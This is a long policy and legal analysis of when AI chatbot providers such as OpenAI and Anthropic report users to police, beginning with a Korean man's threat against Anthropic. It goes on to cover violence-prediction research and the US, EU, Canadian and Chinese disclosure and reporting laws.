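On the afternoon of 24 November 2026, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, became annoyed with Claude's answers and typed that he would go to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up, and that he would send explosives by freight. Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*, reports that Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced him through his internet address, and he found out in December that he had been reported.

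Officers arrived at his flat at about 11 a.m. on 2 December, with a special unit on standby. They found no explosives and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). He said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke.

The case ended about as well as a false referral can, with nobody hurt and no charge. Even so, police searched a man's home because he had lost his temper with software, and newspapers abroad had reported it by the next day. It could have gone much worse if an officer had been more nervous or the man had reached for something at the wrong moment. Other people who are wrongly referred may lose a job, or the visit may stay on a police record and affect how officers treat them next time. Someone who is already unwell may become more frightened and less willing to talk to anybody.

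The threat was hard to dismiss because it named a place and a method, and Anthropic had been dealing with other threats to its staff. But the man lived thousands of miles from the building, and eight days passed before anyone knocked on his door. If he had been serious and nearby, a response that slow would have been useless. A phone call from the local police might have settled the matter with much less trouble, but it would also have given a real bomber time to hide the evidence.

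These visits take up police time as well. If each of the 2,000 extra false referrals in the invented example took two officers half a day, they would use up 2,000 officer-days, not counting any special units. The officers would otherwise have spent that time on other work, some of it protecting people from real threats. Sending more referrals can also make each true one less useful, because a force that has visited 50 harmless people on one company's word may be slow to act on the next referral, even if that one is real.

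### How well experts predict violence

The reviewers in the invented example are very good at their job, perhaps unrealistically so. Professionals who meet people face to face do considerably worse.

In *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others*, Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner (1993) followed patients for six months after a visit to a psychiatric emergency department. They compared 357 patients whom clinicians had thought might become violent with 357 similar patients who had not caused such concern. In the first group, 53% were violent, against 36% in the second. The clinicians' concern therefore had some predictive value, but nearly half of the patients they worried about were not violent. Their predictions about women were no better than chance.

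Structured tools are meant to improve on clinical judgement by making assessors score the same risk factors each time, such as past violence and drug use. Fazel, Singh, Doll and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled studies of 24,827 people. For tools designed to predict violence, a median of 41% of the people rated as higher risk went on to be violent, while 91% of those rated as low risk did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones. The studies covered groups such as prisoners and psychiatric patients, among whom violence is fairly common. Violence is far rarer among chatbot users, so the same tools would be wrong about a much larger share of the people they flagged.

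Threat assessment starts with someone who has already alarmed somebody. A team then investigates whether that person is moving towards an attack and what would stop them. Much of the research behind it comes from schools. The Safe School Initiative (2002), a study of 37 school attacks by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, found that in about four-fifths of cases at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Far fewer attackers had threatened their targets directly. These findings are a good reason to take it seriously when somebody confides a plan to a chatbot. But the study looked only at people who attacked, so it doesn't show what share of the people who talk about an attack go on to carry one out, and that share could be very small.

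Some evidence suggests that threat assessment helps institutions respond more sensibly. In the Virginia model, a school team interviews the student who made the threat and any witnesses, then decides whether the threat was transient, such as a joke or a burst of anger that the student takes back, or substantive, meaning that some intent remains. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*, tested the model in 40 schools. Students who made threats in schools using it were more likely to get counselling and a meeting with their parents, and less likely to get a long suspension. The trial could not show whether the model prevents shootings, which are too rare to measure in 40 schools.

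An AI provider cannot use most of this method. Diab notes that assessors consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, as well as what the person says. An OpenAI employee reading chats cannot interview the user's mother or check whether there is a gun in the house. A provider can use structured criteria to make its reviewers more consistent, and it can see some things that a school cannot, such as months of private messages that grow steadily more specific. But it can do only the first part of a threat assessment, and the argument over thresholds is largely about how readily it should ask someone else to do the rest.

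### Whether to refer more people

Pressure on providers to report more users to the police grew during 2026. The US House members Foushee and Thompson wrote to AI companies about chatbots that "reinforced, rather than dissuaded" violence, and cited OpenAI's silence before the Tumbler Ridge attack. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) describes letters that a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on 3 December. The 21 prosecutors who signed them, including all five of New York City's district attorneys, wrote that many platforms "continually neglect" to flag conversations with clear warning signs or to alert the police.

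The prosecutors want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. They also want chatbots to refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, and to switch into a "crisis protocol" when a user combines an interest in guns with violent or suicidal intent. The user should not be able to undo this by claiming to be role-playing. Companies would have to publish their firearm policies in one place and keep auditing them.

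Much of this would be useful whatever the referral threshold. A protocol that users cannot talk their way out of might prevent some harm without involving the police. On referrals, though, the word "serious" does not define which threats qualify. Everyone agrees that providers should refer serious threats, and OpenAI would say that it already does, but in June 2025 its staff could not agree on whether the messages were serious enough.

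The prosecutors also object that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. Its rule on imminent and credible risks is only a commitment, and OpenAI decides for itself which cases meet it. In February, Eby called for a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities, arguing that a "consistent standard across the country" was the only way to hold them accountable. A common standard could still set a high bar for reporting. Its main advantage is that every provider would treat the same message the same way, and a court or regulator could check whether a company had followed the rule.

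A better reason to lower the threshold is that providers have limited information. A reviewer who is unsure whether a user has a gun can't find out, but a police officer often can. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the history of mental-health crises and the guns, OpenAI had the violent messages, and neither had the other's information. A provider that waits until it is confident may be waiting for information it will never see, so it makes sense to report a case when a quick check by someone else could settle it.

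Diab draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He argues that AI companies see only "fragments of language", often without the context of the person's life, and that they see violent language every day from novelists, gamers and people venting. If the law required them to report threats, they would report doubtful cases to protect themselves (defensive reporting). The police, who already struggle with the volume of digital evidence, would have to sort through these reports. He adds that the professionals closest to the shooter knew far more than OpenAI did and still could not prevent the attack.

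Diab is right that the police would have to do a lot of sorting, and the invented example suggests how much. The argument from Tumbler Ridge is weaker, because even though the police knew about the guns and the illness, the messages might have changed how officers saw that information. Also, Diab objects only to a legal duty. He supports voluntary standards that providers work out with the police and health professionals, and a provider following them could reasonably have referred the June 2025 account.

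Some commentators propose that providers send worrying cases to a "digital safety commission", where trained threat assessors would decide which ones the police needed to see. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the assessors would still have only fragments of information and that the system would still depend on companies scanning private conversations. The first objection depends on the commission's powers. If it could check police and health records, it would have more than fragments, but it would also be a powerful new agency holding sensitive data about people who may have done nothing wrong. The second objection is weaker now because providers already scan conversations for their own reasons.

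Diab also expects some users to stop confiding in chatbots if anything they write could lead to a police report. Nobody knows how many would, but the number probably depends on how well users understand the rule. A user who knows that the company reports only signs of a real plan to hurt someone can still write about hating their boss, while one who has only read about the raid in Namyangju may decide that no angry joke is safe. This is a good reason for Anthropic to publish its threshold, even if it leaves out details that would help people evade detection.

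On balance, OpenAI was right to stop expecting a target, a means and a date. Real attackers may leave out any of them, and people who are joking can easily supply all three. The man in Namyangju gave a target and a method. Referring everyone who writes about violence in a disturbing way would go too far. A provider can instead investigate each doubtful case more thoroughly before calling anyone, by reading older conversations, looking for a second account and asking an expert. This takes staff, but it makes referrals more accurate, which a lower threshold does not.

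### Why providers treat self-harm differently

A user who tells ChatGPT they want to die usually gets a different response from one who threatens somebody else. OpenAI trains the model to offer local crisis resources, encourage the person to contact a professional or someone they trust, and, in the most serious cases, direct them to emergency help. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alert gives them only the information they need to keep their child safe, not the conversation. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom the company could notify if the user seemed to need support.

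OpenAI has cited privacy as its reason for not automatically referring suicidal users to the police. Privacy deserves more weight here than in a case of planned murder. When a man plans to kill his former girlfriend, keeping his plan private protects him at her expense. Someone thinking about suicide is the person in danger, so they have a stronger claim to a say in who finds out. They may also stop talking about it if they expect the police to be called, and lose what could be the only conversation in which anyone is encouraging them to get help.

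Police officers are often the wrong people to send to someone in crisis. Suicidal thoughts are not a crime, and armed officers at the door can frighten the person or turn the visit into a confrontation. A friend, parent or crisis team can often help more, which is presumably why the prosecutors included mental-health teams alongside the police in their letters.

The numbers are also very different. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. No police force could visit that many people, and most of them would be better off without a visit.

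OpenAI's approach has gaps, since a trusted contact only helps users who have chosen one, and no alert goes out about a teenager whose parents never linked their accounts. When someone tells ChatGPT that they are about to act and ignores every suggestion to call for help, there may be nobody else who knows. Sending an ambulance would then be justified if the provider could work out where the person was, because there is very little time and nobody else can act. OpenAI refers planned violence to the police for much the same reason.

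The same person can also be a danger to both themselves and others, as the Florida analyst and the Tumbler Ridge shooter were. If a reviewer files such a person's conversation under self-harm because they sound desperate, the reviewer could send them a helpline number and miss the threat to others. When a user talks about both dying and killing other people, the reviewer should apply the test for violence against others.

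## When privacy law lets a provider hand over a conversation

A reviewer who thinks the company should tell the police about a user must also check whether the law allows it. In the United States, the main rules come from the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote with email and rented computer storage in mind.

### What the Act forbids and allows

The Act applies to companies that carry or store messages for the public. They may not "knowingly divulge to any person or entity the contents" of a communication (quoted in Didwania, 2023). "Contents" includes any information about a message's substance or meaning, so an employee who tells an officer that a user has threatened to shoot someone has disclosed contents, even without showing the chat. Anthropic told police in San Francisco about a user's threat but would not show them the messages. If the Act covers Claude, Anthropic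 needed an exception even to describe the threat, and that exception would probably have let it show the relevant messages too.

Section 2702(b)(8) is the most useful exception for violent threats. Under it, a provider may disclose contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that "an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers the user's name and other account records. The test is whether the provider held that belief in good faith, so a user can't win a claim under the Act merely by proving that he was joking.

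Congress has loosened this test. In 2001 it required a reasonable belief in an "immediate" danger. A year later it required only a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". OpenAI's requirement of an "imminent" risk is therefore stricter than the law. Still, the emergency must require disclosure "without delay", which is harder to show when a user describes shootings for days and names no date. A provider could argue that waiting is dangerous because it doesn't know the date. That seems a fair reading of the requirement, and the good-faith test gives a provider some room to rely on it.

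Under the exception, a provider "may" disclose a conversation, but it does not break the Act by staying silent. Courts have made this less clear for other exceptions. California's Supreme Court held in 2018 that once a user's consent lifts the ban on disclosure, a company must produce the messages if it receives a valid subpoena. That obligation comes from the subpoena, so the ruling doesn't require a provider to volunteer anything. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes an amendment to make clear that key exceptions are permissive.

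The Act's other exceptions fit usage monitoring poorly. One lets a provider tell the police about an apparent crime if it obtained the messages inadvertently, but a company that runs classifiers to look for crimes can hardly call its discoveries inadvertent. Another lets a provider protect its own rights or property, which might cover a threat to bomb Anthropic's offices but would not cover a threat against a user's former girlfriend. A provider may also disclose with the user's consent, and it could argue that users consented by accepting a privacy policy that mentions the police, though a court may want clearer consent.

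The emergency exception covers disclosure only to government bodies, so it doesn't let a provider show the messages to the intended victim or a teenager's parents, even when they could help. It also doesn't cover fraud that puts nobody in physical danger.

### Whether a chat counts as a communication

All of this matters only if the Act covers conversations with chatbots. Unlike an email between two people, these conversations are between a person and a program.

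Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act clearly applies. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the data that passes between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though only a computer answers. They have also counted search queries as contents. In her view, prompts are no different, and the model's replies have the same protection. Pell and Salgado argue similarly from the Act's history that Congress wanted to protect people who upload data for their own use, with no "other" to receive it.

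Federal agents have acted as if this is right. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the Act when he applied for a warrant to get a suspect's chats from OpenAI. The FBI used a warrant to get a stalking suspect's prompts from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent in Maine may have just reused his template for email warrants, and the xAI warrant is sealed, so the public doesn't know which law it cited. A careful agent might well get a warrant without being sure that the Act required one.

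A better objection is that OpenAI may not be a communications provider. Courts have held that an online shop or an airline is not one just because customers send it messages through its website. When someone types a prompt into ChatGPT, OpenAI looks more like the shop than the postal service, because its own software processes the message and generates the reply.

The Act's second category, companies that store or process data for customers, fits a chatbot provider better. But the ban applies to those companies only if they lack authority to use the contents to provide services other than storage or processing. In *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), a man charged with murdering his brother wanted messages from Snap and Meta. The California Court of Appeal decided that the companies' ability to access and use customers' information for their own business "takes them outside the strictures of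 the Act". OpenAI uses many consumers' chats to improve its models, so the same reasoning could put the consumer version of ChatGPT outside the Act. The reasoning would be less persuasive for a business account whose contract forbids that use.

California's Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, and GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court* lists the case as fully briefed in January 2025. The EFF, a digital rights group, wants the court to overrule the decision, warning that providers could otherwise choose to disclose users' messages to any other corporation. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes an opposing coalition that includes groups from Pakistan and India, whose citizens also store their messages with American companies.

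### Judge Corley's order

On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed in the lawsuits over the shooting. OpenAI had cited the police investigation in Canada, the Stored Communications Act and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley found all three reasons insufficient. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She dismissed OpenAI's "vague reference" to the province's privacy law.

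Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that Corley found OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI cannot consent to disclosure. She ordered the plaintiffs to file their complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for weapons instructions and the names of third parties. She left the complete chat logs for a later motion.

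This is weaker than a ruling that the Act does not cover ChatGPT. Anyone who wants to seal court records has to give specific and compelling reasons, and OpenAI did not. A district judge's decision does not bind other courts, and another judge who hears fuller arguments could reach the opposite conclusion.

The remark about consent may matter more. Under the Act, a provider may disclose a message if its intended recipient consents. If a prompt is a message to OpenAI, then OpenAI may be the intended recipient and could consent to disclosing chats to almost anyone, even if the Act applied. Courts may resist that reading, because the Act would then give users very little protection against the company they are talking to.

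"Not barred" means only that this Act does not prevent the disclosure, but other laws or the company's own promises might.

| What the provider wants to do | If the Act covers chats | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tell US police about a danger to life | Allowed if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency | Not barred |
| Tell US police about a fraud | Needs another exception | Not barred |
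| Show the messages to an intended victim | Needs another exception | Not barred |
| Refuse to give police the chats without a warrant | Can generally rely on the Act | Has to rely on the Constitution |

On either reading, the Act would have let OpenAI tell the FBI about the user's messages in June 2025 if its staff had believed the messages showed an emergency.

The last row of the table could matter to far more users, since most police requests don't involve emergencies. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable government searches, but under the third-party doctrine, people can lose that protection for information they give to a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that the Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018, in a case about phone location records. Speakers on a panel described by the law firm Perkins Coie argued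 that chats deserve similar protection because chatbots have become essential to modern life. If courts agree, the police will need a warrant whatever happens to the Act.

### When a company searches on the state's behalf

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop private companies from searching their own systems and reporting what they find. The police may then examine what the company has already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called drug agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to look again without a warrant because they learned nothing beyond what the employees had already seen.

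But if the state makes the company search, the company may count as the state's agent, and its search then needs the same justification as a police search. If the search lacks that justification, a court can exclude the evidence from the trial, so a law that requires searches to catch dangerous users could make some of them harder to convict.

In *United States v. Ackerman*, AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email to a known child abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Courthouse News reports that no AOL employee had looked at any of the files, but NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. In 2016, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, partly because of its special legal duties, and that it had gone further than merely repeating AOL's search.

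In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four attachments to images that its employees had judged illegal. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's copies before a police investigator did so without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a new search, because the investigator saw what the images showed, whereas Google had learned only that they matched. Two other appeals courts had allowed police to open matched files, treating the match as nearly certain proof of the contents.

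In both cases, the problem was what people outside the company did with the files. The judges did not treat AOL's or Google's own scan as a government search. LawAI, a research institute, points out that US law requires companies to report child abuse material they detect but does not require them to look for it, and that this has generally survived constitutional challenges. The law could likewise require companies to report threats to life that they detect, without requiring them to look for any. A duty to scan every chat for threats would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because the government would have ordered the search.

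Heavy government pressure might have the same effect as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged them. Park (2025) raises a related concern about the Cooper Davis Act, a bill that would require providers to report drug crimes and forbid them from deliberately remaining ignorant of violations. Park expects the ban on deliberate ignorance to encourage large automated searches, and stresses that recognising a drug crime depends heavily on context. The same is true of threats, so a search for them would expose many more innocent conversations than a search for copies of known images.

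Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off. If they require providers only to report the misuse they find, a provider can reduce its obligations by looking less. If they also require providers to look for misuse, courts may exclude the resulting evidence. Requiring only reporting seems better while large providers have their own reasons to scan, including protecting their services and reputations, but it does little about a provider that would rather not know about misuse.

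*Wilson* also gives providers a reason to have a person read a conversation before referring it. If an employee has read the threatening messages, the police can usually read them without conducting a new search. If the company sends a year of chats but staff have read only two pages, the police would be safer getting a warrant for the rest. A referral with no human review would be the riskiest. When a classifier flags new text as threatening, the result is much less certain than a match to a known image, and in *Wilson* even a match did not let the police open the files without a warrant.

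The danger to a prosecution is real but easy to exaggerate. Ackerman eventually lost because NCMEC had acted in good faith under the law as people then understood it. In a similar case over seven emails that AOL had flagged, the Tenth Circuit (2024) admitted the evidence because investigators would inevitably have discovered it. Excluding evidence from a trial also doesn't stop the police from warning a victim or visiting a suspect beforehand. A reviewer who thinks someone may die soon should therefore not stay silent for fear of harming a later prosecution.

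The state can also order a search openly, with a judge's approval. The Maine warrant to OpenAI sought the account behind two specific prompts and their replies, which suggests the company can search its chats by their wording. Pfefferkorn worries about broader warrants that would identify everyone who typed a certain phrase. Similar warrants for phones in a given area grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, before Google changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

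### Lawful grounds in Europe and Canada

Under European law, the argument over what counts as a communication doesn't matter, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data of any kind, including a chat with a machine. A company needs a lawful ground each time it uses or shares such data, and three of the grounds in the GDPR could support a report to the police.

The simplest ground for disclosure is a legal obligation, such as the EU's rule that hosting services must report suspected threats to life. Another is the need to protect someone's vital interests, which suits a case such as a planned murder, though the GDPR's preamble discourages relying on this ground where another clearly fits. The third is the company's legitimate interests, if the user's rights do not outweigh them. Under the preamble, these interests can include reporting a possible crime to the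 authorities in an individual case.

That last ground has limits. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial company cannot in principle justify processing users' data by an interest in helping the police, because helping the police is unrelated to its business. The preamble and the ruling are compatible if the preamble is about reporting a particular suspect and the ruling is about gathering data on everybody. On that reading, a provider can more easily justify reporting one dangerous user than scanning millions of users for the police's benefit. The need to keep its own service safe would be a better justification for the scanning.

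Conversations about violence often contain details of the user's mental health, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data. A company can rely on vital interests to share health data only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a user who would refuse does not meet that test. Unless another law authorises sharing the health data, the company has good reason to send the threat and the details needed to find the user, and leave out months of messages about depression.

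Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose information in two relevant situations. The company may tell a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime, including one that someone is about to commit. It may also tell any person who needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This emergency permission is broader than the American one because it could cover disclosure to a parent or an intended victim. But the company must then inform the user in writing without delay, which could alert an attacker, so the crime permission may be safer when the recipient is the police.

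These provisions permit disclosure, and Canadian politicians have been debating whether to go further. Osman (2026), in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears*, reports that the law professor Emily Laidlaw supports including chatbots in online safety legislation but wants a very narrow threshold for sharing conversations. A bill from the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner would have a judge decide whether anyone may access personal information. That protects users well when the police ask for data, but the bill would need an exception for urgent referrals from the company, because an attack could happen before the hearing.

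### When the user lives somewhere else

The American emergency exception does not clearly cover foreign police, because the Act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*, explains that a company may voluntarily give a foreign government account details such as a name or internet address. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI might be able to give the Canadian police a user's name but not the reason for concern about her.

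One solution is to tell the FBI and let it contact the other country, as Anthropic did with the man in Namyangju. This can be slow, and in his case it took eight days. OpenAI has promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, which should be faster. If courts decide that the Act covers chats, Congress ought to extend the emergency exception to trusted foreign police forces.

Foreign police who want the contents of chats from a US company normally have to go through a treaty process that ends with an American judge. Only Britain and Australia have agreements that let their authorities ask the company directly. OpenAI serves users in most of Europe through an Irish company, so requests for their data fall under Irish law.

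Some police forces should not receive referrals. For example, a user in a country that jails dissidents might write angrily about a minister while planning a banned protest, and a classifier might flag the chat as a threat. The local police might welcome the referral. Even if the user is planning violence, the conversation may name friends who have done nothing except attend a meeting.

People in repressive countries can also be victims of bombings and murders. If a user describes a bomb in a market and the provider tells no one, people could die. The provider could pass on the place and time but withhold the user's name, although that may not be enough to stop the attack. Going through the US government adds a second review, but it also involves another government with its own interests. A reviewer with an hour to act can't research a country's courts, so providers should decide in advance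 for which countries they will refer users directly to the authorities, use an intermediary, or send only a warning about the danger.

### What companies promise, and what governments request

In its policy on government data requests, OpenAI promises to comply with legal demands only if they are consistent with international human rights norms. The clause on emergencies lacks this condition. There, OpenAI promises to consider requests case by case under applicable law. An authoritarian government could try to exploit that clause by describing a peaceful protest as a danger to life. OpenAI does require officers to explain the emergency, why they have no time to get a court order, and how the data would help, but it should also apply the human rights condition to emergency requests.

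OpenAI's policy is to tell users before it hands their data to a government that demands it, unless the law forbids this or notice could be dangerous. The policy includes no equivalent promise to users whom OpenAI reports on its own initiative. Telling these users beforehand could be reckless, but once the police have closed a case, the user has a good claim to know what the company sent.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure in more cases than the American emergency exception does, because the policy also covers serious harm to property. If the Act covers Claude, the policy would allow Anthropic to disclose a user's plan to burn down an empty warehouse, but the exception might not.

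OpenAI publishes figures on the government requests it receives. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from its half-yearly report, and those for 2026 come from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of government request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as a name or payment record | 224 | 146 | 620 |
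| Contents of chats or files | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to about four-fifths of content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. It may have found most of the emergencies unconvincing, or it may have had no matching account or useful data. With so few emergency requests, the low rate is weak evidence that OpenAI is strict.

These figures do not include OpenAI's own referrals. An officer makes an emergency request when already worried about somebody, whereas the company initiates a referral, often about someone the police have never heard of. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with 28 emergency requests in the previous six months, so counting only the emergency requests would badly understate its contact with the police. A case can appear in both counts if a referral leads an officer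 to come back with a warrant for the rest of the chats. If OpenAI published how often that happens, outsiders would have some idea of how many referrals the police thought worth pursuing.

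## Reports the law already requires

American federal law requires online companies to report the sexual abuse of children, and OpenAI and Anthropic together sent more than 140,000 such reports in the first half of 2026. Privacy law lets a provider tell the police about a planned murder but does not require it to.

### Child sexual abuse material

Section 2258A of the U.S. federal criminal code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires a provider to report an apparent offence once it has "actual knowledge" of it, for example because a user has uploaded an image of child sexual abuse. The provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors into sexual activity.

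If the facts indicate only that someone may be planning to make or share abuse images, the law allows the provider to report those facts but does not require it.

The law also requires very little in a report. The provider must give its own contact details and report the facts, but it has "sole discretion" over whether to include information such as the user's identity, their location or the image itself. A report without this information might satisfy the law without giving the police a suspect.

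The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, extended the time a provider has to preserve what it reported from 90 days to a year. It also raised the fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. A company with at least 100 million monthly users faces up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for a later one, and a smaller company faces up to $600,000 and $850,000. Even the highest fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so it probably complies more out of fear of bad publicity.

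The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* gives providers that report a legal protection called a safe harbour. It generally bars lawsuits and criminal charges against a company for making a report or preserving the material. It does not cover misconduct, such as a report that an employee makes out of malice.

The law expressly does not require providers to monitor users or to "search, screen, or scan for" abuse. This helps keep a company's own scanning from counting as a government search, but it also means that a provider that never looks will rarely learn of abuse it must report.

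The duty may not cover chatbots, although the companies act as if it does. The law firm Orrick (2024) notes that the duty applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two categories as in the Stored Communications Act. Judge Corley found in December that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If a court went further and held that ChatGPT belongs to neither category, section 2258A would no longer require OpenAI to report, and OpenAI might also lose the safe harbour. Congress could remove the doubt by adding AI services to the definition.

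### What the report counts can show

OpenAI's reports have increased enormously in two years.

| OpenAI's reports to NCMEC | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports from OpenAI rose about 79-fold in the first year, but the number of images and videos they covered rose only about 23-fold. An average report covered more than three images or videos in early 2024 and about one a year later, so part of the increase probably came from a change in how OpenAI grouped what it found. OpenAI attributed the rise to more users, more products that accept images and a larger capacity to review reports. Each of these would increase the count even if the share of users who upload abuse images had stayed the same.

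The figures don't show how many people were involved either. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one image, and that it sends supplementary reports in the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse of a child. A count of distinct users would be much more informative. It would also help to know how many reports led the police to a suspect or a child, though OpenAI would have to get that number from NCMEC and the police.

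Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) divides its reports by how the company found the material. Of 15,079 reports between January and June 2026, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a minor. Anthropic does not account for the remaining 254.

OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The companies have different numbers of users and different products, and they may count differently, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's users are more prone to misuse or that Anthropic misses more of it.

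Both figures are small compared with the whole system. NCMEC received more than 35.9 million reports in 2023, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *New Minor Safety Obligations for Online Services*, and only 4,700 of them involved generative AI. OpenAI has to report abuse images that users upload to ChatGPT even if AI had no part in making them, so the gap between OpenAI's figure of 126,597 and those 4,700 doesn't show that AI-generated abuse images have increased sharply.

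About 84% of Anthropic's reports began with a match to a known image. The image is itself evidence of a crime, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. For planned violence, there is no similar list of known material for software to check against. A report about a planned shooting would most resemble the 193 in the last group, where staff may have to work out from a conversation what somebody intends. If a law copied section 2258A for violent threats, almost all the reports made under it would be of this kind, which makes up about 1% of Anthropic's reports now.

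### Suspected threats to life in the EU

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) already imposes a fairly general duty to report threats to life or safety. It applies to hosting services of every size. When a service becomes aware of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty covers crimes that have taken place, are under way or are "likely to take place".

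The provider reports to the member state where the crime, the suspect or the victim is. If it can't tell which country that is, it can inform the authorities in the country where it has its EU base, or Europol, the EU's police agency.

Article 18 sets no deadline in hours. Unlike OpenAI's published policy, it also covers threats that aren't imminent. Suppose a user in Lyon writes for days about shooting people at his old school but never mentions a date. If OpenAI's reviewers decided that the threat was credible but not imminent, the company's policy would allow them not to report him. Article 18 would require them to report him if they suspected that he was likely to do it. OpenAI's threshold may be too high to satisfy Article 18, unless its staff apply a different one to European users.

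Article 18 applies to that conversation only if a chatbot is a hosting service, a disputed question that also determines whether a banned user must get a statement of reasons. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, the duty covers private chats, because Article 18 is not limited to what users publish. OpenAI would find it awkward to deny that the duty applies, since its DSA reporting covers ChatGPT, but Anthropic may think that ordinary Claude chats fall outside it.

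A provider that fails to make a required report risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas a mistaken report has almost no consequences for it. This gives providers an incentive to report defensively, and "suspicion" is a low bar. The DSA does limit this somewhat. It forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and its preamble gives grave crimes as examples of what to report: terrorism, human trafficking and the sexual abuse of children. The duty also doesn't apply if a reviewer concludes that a violent story is only fiction, because the provider then has no suspicion to report.

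Nobody outside the companies can tell how many Article 18 reports chatbot providers send, if any, because the transparency reports that the DSA requires don't have to include the number.

The EU also has a regulation on terrorist content, which has applied since June 2022. A hosting service that becomes aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life must promptly inform the police. National authorities can order a service to remove terrorist content within an hour. The regulation covers services only insofar as they spread information to the public. It could apply to a custom GPT that somebody publishes to recruit attackers, but it would not cover a private chat in which one person plans a bombing.

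### Wider duties in China and Germany

China has the broadest reporting duty. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity must act against the account, for example with warnings, restrictions or closure, keep the records and report to the competent authorities. The article sets no fixed deadline. The provider must also report illegal content it discovers and stop its model from generating such content.

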